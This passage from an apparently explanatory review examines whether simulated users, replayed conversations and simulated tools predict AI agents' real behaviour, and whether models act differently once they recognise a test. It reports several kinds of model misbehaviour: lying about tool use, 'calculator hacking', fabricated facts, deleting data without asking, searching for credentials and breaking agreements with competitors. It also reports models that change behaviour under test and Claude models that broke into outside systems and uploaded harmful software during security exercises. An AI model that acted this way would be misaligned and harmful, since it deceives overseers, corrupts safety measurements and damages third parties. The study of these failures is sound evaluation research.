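Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who caused the failure. The agent alone caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. The customer alone caused 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore underestimate how often an agent must handle customers who misunderstand or omit something. However, the participants were acting out written instructions, and someone with a real order might be less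 likely to forget what they wanted.

### What simulated users volunteer, how they object and how they rate

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models playing the same customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups of people covered every task, and GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often than with people when the simulator was one of four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human, which the researchers attributed to those models' difficulty following complex instructions.

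Simulated customers volunteer more information than real ones. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight. About 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent that has only talked to simulated customers like this one has had little practice asking for missing details.

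Simulated users also object less when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the human participant answered "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. When GPT-4o played the customer in the same task, the agent explained that a booking was not for the trip the customer had described. The simulated customer apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. Across all tasks, simulators used less accusatory language than people. GPT-4o suggested a different approach in 19% of its messages, compared with 8% for people. These percentages come from searches for typical words and phrases in all messages, so they do not measure how users respond to a particular error.

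After each conversation, the participants rated the agent, and the researchers had language models rate it too. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people did for most aspects of the experience. On average, its ratings were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for whether the rater would use the agent again. But it gave slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

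The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check as well. They judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants may have been wrong in some of these cases, because a customer can leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong item. Even so, a pass rate is a poor measure of satisfaction.

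A simulator that talks more like a person does not necessarily give a more accurate success rate. GPT-5.1 scored 88 out of 100 for similarity to people in its reactions to problems, but its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 17.2 points across five levels of difficulty. GPT-4o was much less lifelike, scoring only 32 for similarity in communication style, yet its average gap was 9.6 points. The equivalent gap between groups of human participants was 8.1 points, only slightly smaller than GPT-4o's.

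Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the simulator by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

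Both τ-bench studies show that simulated customers can give the wrong success rate. Because the studies had people talk to only one agent, they don't show whether simulated customers would also rank several agents incorrectly.

Simulated users can also match people's overall behaviour while making different individual choices. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people shopped with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and a language model then repeated the tasks in the role of each participant. The model's decisions about whether to buy matched the participants' with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1, but a model that always bought would also score 0.9 if 82% of the participants bought something. The person and the model chose the same product in only about 2% of the pairs. Such a simulator might help to estimate how many conversations end in a purchase, but it would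 not reliably predict which products people buy.

### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, describes a randomised trial in which people got far less medical knowledge out of AI assistants than the assistants contained. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the cause might be and what kind of care to seek, from treatment at home to an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

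When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right care in fewer than 44.2%.

The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases. A developer who tested with them would have noticed that knowledge gets lost in conversation, but would still have expected nearly twice the success rate real users achieved. Real users often left out important symptoms, and they did not always use the right suggestion when the assistant made it.

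The participants imagined their symptoms, and the assistants were from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to sick people using current models. The comparison between simulated and real participants is stronger evidence, because both groups used the same descriptions and assistants.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Conversations with customers can also change how an agent runs a business over weeks or months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, but customers' purchases come only from a formula. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, the usual sales at that price and how strongly sales react to price changes. The formula then adjusts daily sales for the price, the day of the week, the season,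 the weather and the variety of goods, and adds random variation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold goods over five runs. One human tester ended with $844. The runs varied widely. In one, Claude treated goods as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and eventually tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, then worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, an experiment that put a later Claude model in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic described a second phase with better results.

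| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best result) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Customers | a formula | staff who could message the agent | staff in three cities, later also journalists |
| Tools | email, web search, notes, stock and cash records | web search, notes, chat, control of checkout prices | also a customer database, purchase costs and a web browser |
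| Goods | ordinary vending machine products | also special requests, such as tungsten cubes | also custom-made clothing and gifts |
| Result | profit on average | loss | few loss-making weeks by the end |

Some of the losses clearly came from the customers. Staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, and persuaded it to stock metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula, so none of them ask for discounts, and even a perfect score would not show whether an agent can refuse one. Petersson told PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, that customers' ability to interact with the agent was the main reason for the difference in performance.

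Other mistakes had less to do with persuasion. The agent told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, quoted prices without checking its costs, and announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. Anthropic attributes many of the problems to inadequate tools and instructions, and calls learning and memory "substantial challenges". The model, the tools and the range of goods all differed from those in the simulation, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from the customers. Measuring that would require testing the same model and tools with both simulated and real customers.

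The improvement in phase two has several possible causes too. Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item and made it research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also appointed a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but this second agent tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied. The staff had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic then invited reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* to try to trick the agent, and they too found ways to get free goods. *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, puts the project's losses at more than $1,000.

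Results from other offices also suggest that the problem went beyond one model. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines, six language models and more than 500 customers. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, and one sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. But the machines were in the offices of AI and related companies, where people tried to trick the agents several times a day. Andon Labs acknowledges that this makes the tests less realistic. An agent that fails there might do better with customers who aren't trying to trick it.

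Andon Labs has since used its experience with real machines to make the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the new version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a variant where several agents compete, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times in August 2026. It also broke 11 agreements with its competitors. Its balance can't be compared with the earlier results because the agents were competing.

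Andon Labs has moved on to larger real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm (AI Engineer, 2026). These may reveal more customer behaviour that the simulation lacks.

### Screening candidates before a live test

Developers can still use imperfect simulated users to decide which versions of an agent to test with real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank does this for the agent that answers questions about bank cards. The team first states what a proposed change should improve and how it will judge the result. Simulated customers then talk to both the current and new versions, and a language model scores the conversations. If the new version meets the standard, it becomes eligible for a live A/B test, in which some real customers get the new version and others get the old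 one. Nubank uses the live results to decide whether to adopt the new version.

To check the simulator, the team compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent already in use. The table shows the average failure rate over five checks, such as whether the agent verified the customer's information.

| Version | Real customers | Simulated customers | Simple simulator |
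|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

The main simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions, and its scores correlated with the real ones at 0.74. With only four versions, a correlation at least this high would occur about 13% of the time even if the scores were unrelated. The simple simulator, a language model with direct instructions and no detailed plan for each conversation, ranked the best version last. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the main simulator.

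The simulated customers were not very lifelike. They typically wrote 111 words per conversation, while real customers wrote 19. Seven experts who saw a mix of real and simulated transcripts identified 70% of the simulated ones. This lack of realism may matter less for screening than for estimating a failure rate.

Nubank then used the simulator to develop an agent that handles a wider range of card problems. In simulation, the first version transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of conversations. Three revisions were worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and a fourth reduced the rate to 16.0%. Nubank found the three apparent regressions without exposing real customers to them.

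In a live test, the new agent resolved 4.9 percentage points more cases without human help than the older card agent. Its customer satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics, was 36.7 points higher. But the older agent handled fewer kinds of request, and the test did not include the new agent's first version. The test supports releasing the new agent, but it does not show that the improvement measured in simulation was real.

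The team also tried 29 combinations of language model and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose Qwen3.5, although it failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Before testing it on customers, they reduced these failures by changing its instructions. In the live test, the share of cases resolved without human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction.

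The study reports no live results for the rejected candidates, so the simulator may have discarded some that would have done well. The simulator also generates the answers that the agent receives from the bank's systems, so it cannot reveal faults in those systems. These errors are tolerable for screening. Nubank misses an improvement if the simulator rejects a good version, but it still runs a live test before adopting any version that passes, including a bad one.

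## Can replayed conversations forecast a new model's behaviour?

A developer whose chatbot is already in use has records of what real people wrote, so it can test a new model without simulated users. OpenAI's method, which Williams and colleagues call Deployment Simulation, replays these conversations with the new model. They compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates they measured after release. Their comparison is the most direct test so far of whether simulation can predict how often a chat model will misbehave.

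### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product, including tools such as web search.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
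4. **Freeze and forecast.** The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for the language model that grades the replies. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as inventing the result of a web search. The sample leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

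The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The published results use this second set.

The final check cannot reveal every error. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so a kind of lie it overlooks would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate. For misalignment, the grader also relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If future models' chains of thought no longer reveal their intentions, both counts could fall together.

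### More or less misbehaviour than before

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test for this, called challenging prompts, made up of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 predictions to compare over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and challenging prompts in seven (54%). Over all 27, simulation was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

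The gap of five comes partly from extremism. In all three releases, neither the old nor the new model produced any extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, so that test predicted no change and was counted as wrong three times. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and challenging prompts in seven. Simulation's predictions about extremism were also fragile. For GPT-5.4, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of about one case in a sample of about 200,000.

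Selecting the cases by how much the real rate changed also requires information that a developer lacks before release, when they have only the forecast and must decide whether to believe it. In the published rates for these nine categories, simulation predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them, which is a good record for a test that needs no specially written prompts.

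These predictions come from comparing a simulation of the old model with one of the new model, so an error that affects both equally cancels out, as with the robot rankings. In one example of a simulation error, the simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 56.0.

### How close the rates were

Williams and colleagues measure the error in a rate as a factor, so that an overestimate and an underestimate count equally:

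error = max(forecast / real rate, real rate / forecast).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 over 60 pairs.

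That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 would have worked almost as well. Some faults are over a hundred times as common as others, and common faults tend to stay common from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the "no change" forecast, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

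The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
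| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the "no change" forecast missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

The researchers had registered a statistical test of whether simulation would beat the "no change" forecast. If a fault occurs K times in N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score is

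−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score means that the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. Simulation scored lower in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the test did not support the claim that it is better (p = 0.66). The result is closer to a tie than a loss, because the average depends heavily on a few common faults. Simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and a clearly worse one if lying about tools were excluded.

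Simulation gave better forecasts than the rates estimated from challenging prompts in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues argue that simulation is most useful when behaviour changes. Simulation beat the "no change" forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and in three of the other nine. The first group favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong there by definition, and nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rates, the simulated rates implied a change of at least 1.5 times in eight categories, and the direction was right in five of them. Comparing a simulated rate directly with a real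 one is therefore riskier than comparing two simulated rates.

### Separating the two sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The fault tripled when the forecast was for it to almost disappear, which made the forecast 21 times too low.

To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates for each fault:

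- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replying in GPT-5.2's conversations
- O, from GPT-5.4 replying again in its own conversations
- R, the real rate

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

F / R = (F / O) · (O / R).

F and O come from the same model in the same test environment, so F/O measures the effect of using old conversations. O and R come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so O/R measures the effect of using the test environment instead of the real product.

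The environment caused most of the large errors. Replacing the old conversations with new ones changed each rate by at most about 2.5 times, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. Tools remain a problem because a search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

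OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, gives results from an improved version of the replay method. When GPT-5.5 replied again in its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misalignment.

The improvements also made earlier forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for that model but called the method "still experimental". By the time real rates were available, the measurement process had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare them with the forecasts. A developer can test a forecast only if it keeps the old graders and software running until the results arrive.

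### After a larger change in the product

The effect of using old conversations was small here but may not be small for other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were close successors in the same product, released about three months apart, and people asked them for similar things. For the typical fault, rates still varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

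Recent conversations cannot contain requests that people will make only after the new model is released. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the next version can also manage email. If 5% of messages then concern email, and the model misbehaves in 200 of every 100,000 replies to them, the overall rate rises to 19.5 per 100,000. Replaying old conversations would still give 10, however many the developer used. The researchers say their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

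An experiment with much older conversations gives some idea of how a larger shift affects forecasts. Williams and colleagues had three newer models reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. The forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For ordinary chat, then, conversations two or three years out of date were still useful for forecasting.

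Replayed conversations were much worse at forecasting faults connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, which left few occasions for such faults. Imperfect tools may also have contributed, but the result suggests that old conversations could become the main source of error when people start using a model for a different kind of work.

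WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can use it, while only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Outsiders also cannot read most models' full chain of thought. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model flagged problems in their replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973. This agreement does not validate either ranking, because neither test measures real use. The researchers suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as giving in to a bad request, rather than rare and serious ones.

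### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts on the world. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times before it finishes a task. The original files and services may have changed by the time of the test. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

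Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator had four aids:

- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool requests and responses
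- read-only access to network services

Another language model judged realism by comparing two versions of the end of a task, one real and one simulated, and choosing which it thought was real. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Simulated and real versions can differ even if a judge cannot tell them apart. The researchers had adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this judge, although they also strengthened the judge during that process. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, a newer model acting as judge chose the simulated version only 42% of the time. The record of the original task is also less helpful when the new model takes a different approach, which is more likely the more it differs from its predecessor.

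Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more relevant check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as in real use, with the difference roughly within the margin of error. Before GPT-5.6's release, simulation predicted that it would more often take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

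The next forecast was for a decrease. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks produced 34 such actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. But OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people give the agent different tasks. Graders also flagged Astra more often than GPT-5.6 for searching for passwords and other credentials.

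### One reply at a time

Because the new model writes only one reply, the user's messages are all reactions to the old model. If the new model would have flattered a user from the start, the replay can't show how the conversation would have developed. Adding more turns would require a simulated user, and studies of customer-service agents have found errors in simulated users' tone and frankness.

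This limitation seems to have mattered little for GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.4's own conversations, where users had responded to its earlier replies, changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Both findings come from models that behave much alike, so they are weaker evidence about a model whose conversations are very different.

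### Faults too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations lowers this limit, but measuring faults half as common takes about twice as many replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead extrapolates from the queries most likely to cause harm, and reports forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

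Finding a new kind of fault takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated audit will detect any new fault that appears at least ten times. In the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, a fault with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, so the researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment was as common as 2.9 per 100,000. This conclusion depends on their assumption about the audit, which is supported by only one success. Run in retrospect on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking, which was then new and fairly common.

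## What if a system recognises a test, or mistakes reality for one?

A simulation can reproduce a situation accurately and still give the wrong failure rate if the system reacts to being in a simulation. This differs from ordinary low fidelity, such as the excess weight of Hickok's simulated bin, which was present whether or not the robot's software could detect it. A language model processes its whole prompt, including signs that someone wrote it as a test, and may respond to them. Repeating the test repeats the same signs, and a more capable model may detect more of them.

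### A failure rate that depends on recognition

Let q be the share of test runs that the model takes for a test, and q′ the share of real interactions that it takes for one. Suppose it fails at rate f when it thinks it is being tested and at rate g when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

rate in the test − rate in deployment = (q − q′) · (f − g).

In the following invented examples, the model takes 99% of test runs and 5% of real interactions for tests.

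| Model | Fails when it suspects a test | Fails otherwise | Test result | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful when tested | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Less careful when tested | 4% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Unaffected | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If the developer requires a failure rate below 1%, the test wrongly clears the first model and raises a false alarm about the second. A false alarm might occur because a model concludes that its actions in a test have no real consequences and is less careful. The third model recognises almost every test, yet its result is accurate, so evidence that models recognise tests is not enough to show that the results are wrong.

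### Measuring recognition

Researchers can give a model a conversation transcript and ask whether it came from a test or real use. They can also search the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Williams and colleagues did both with GPT-5.2, and also looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the model.

| Measure | Real ChatGPT traffic | Traditional tests |
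|---|---|---|
| Labels the transcript an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasons about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

When GPT-5.2 wrote new replies in its own past conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the results as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The model seemed to recognise traditional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled often came from people testing its abilities or seeking help with school assignments.

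Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test gives something close to an upper limit on recognition, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) put such questions to 12 models about 746 transcripts. The probability that a model gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families, the newest model always scored highest.

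The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. For one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of transcripts as evaluations when asked about the motive behind them, but over 89% when asked about their origin. Mentioning evaluation may also make a model more suspicious. This can distort Li and colleagues' measure if suspicion rises mostly for ambiguous transcripts, but not if it rises equally for all of them.

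The chain of thought gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Summaries of the reasoning can also leave out remarks about being tested. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found more signs of evaluation awareness in the full reasoning than in the summaries.

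Some of what is measured as test recognition is only sensitivity to format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used prompts in which benchmark-style and casual wording each appeared in both tests and real use. One model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.676 at telling tests from real use on ordinary transcripts, but 0.508 on these prompts, which is close to guessing. If a test has a format that users rarely use, a reaction to that format can still distort the test as much as real understanding would.

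### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent report, tested the effect of adding a statement to the instructions that safety researchers would review the response. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the review in its reasoning. In *Value Leakage*, a similar note reduced the measured bias of almost all models on a task that checks whether a model's own values influence its answers.

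Nayan and colleagues varied the framing of 200 harmful requests for 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. These framings affect behaviour, but they may do so by making a request sound more or less serious. A model that recognises a test without being told might behave differently.

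Studies differ on whether models behave differently when they remark, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models make such remarks more often and that this inflates their measured safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which the remarks had little effect on behaviour. A correlation between the remarks and safer behaviour does not show that one causes the other, because a crudely written harmful request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse.

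A model's behaviour also depends on the purpose it attributes to a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's rate of complying with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for the researchers. If so, tests could overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use.

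Other researchers change the model's internal activity directly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) located activity associated with test awareness in several open models and strengthened or weakened it. This significantly changed behaviour on safety tasks, in ways that differed between models. Such experiments are hard to interpret because the same activity may also control refusal.

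In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity differs when a model writes that it is being tested, and held 5,000 of them at their usual level for other text. The share of responses with remarks about testing fell from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and test, to at most 1.4%. Refusals also fell in the model QwQ-32B, but the loss of these remarks explained only 4–10% of that decrease. About half of it came from a direct effect of the neurons on refusal. Earlier experiments of this kind may therefore have overestimated how much of the change in behaviour was due to awareness.

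Removing remarks about testing from a model's reasoning does not make a test valid, because the model may still behave differently when tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add more type hints, a kind of code annotation, when a task looked like a test. They regenerated the reasoning until it no longer mentioned testing. One model still used type hints 7 points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result shows that behaviour can change without any remark about testing, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

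The experiments show that signs of a test can change a model's behaviour considerably. They don't provide a general way to correct test results, because the direction of the change depends on the model, the task and what the model takes the test to be about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

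### When models took the real internet for part of an exercise

A model can also mistake real use for a test. If it is less careful when it thinks a situation is simulated, this mistake can cause damage.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the first three. In each of these exercises, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

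In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis and added the fourth incident. The company had rerun the models from points in the original records, sometimes after changing the evidence they were shown.

| Model | How its reasoning described the real systems | What stopped it in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | simulated | a plain statement that the target was real |
| Internal research model | simulated, until it recognised a real company | a statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
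| Claude Opus 4.7 | real, but part of the exercise | a plain statement that access was prohibited |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | part of the exercise, but never simulated | no reruns |

Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own, and they judged that 79% of it was from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real in its reasoning. Part of this gap is reasonable because the copies, unlike the original, had not been told that there was no internet access.

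Mythos 5's behaviour in the reruns is harder to excuse. Anthropic added signs that the system was real at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of responses in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. When the evidence made it explicit that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

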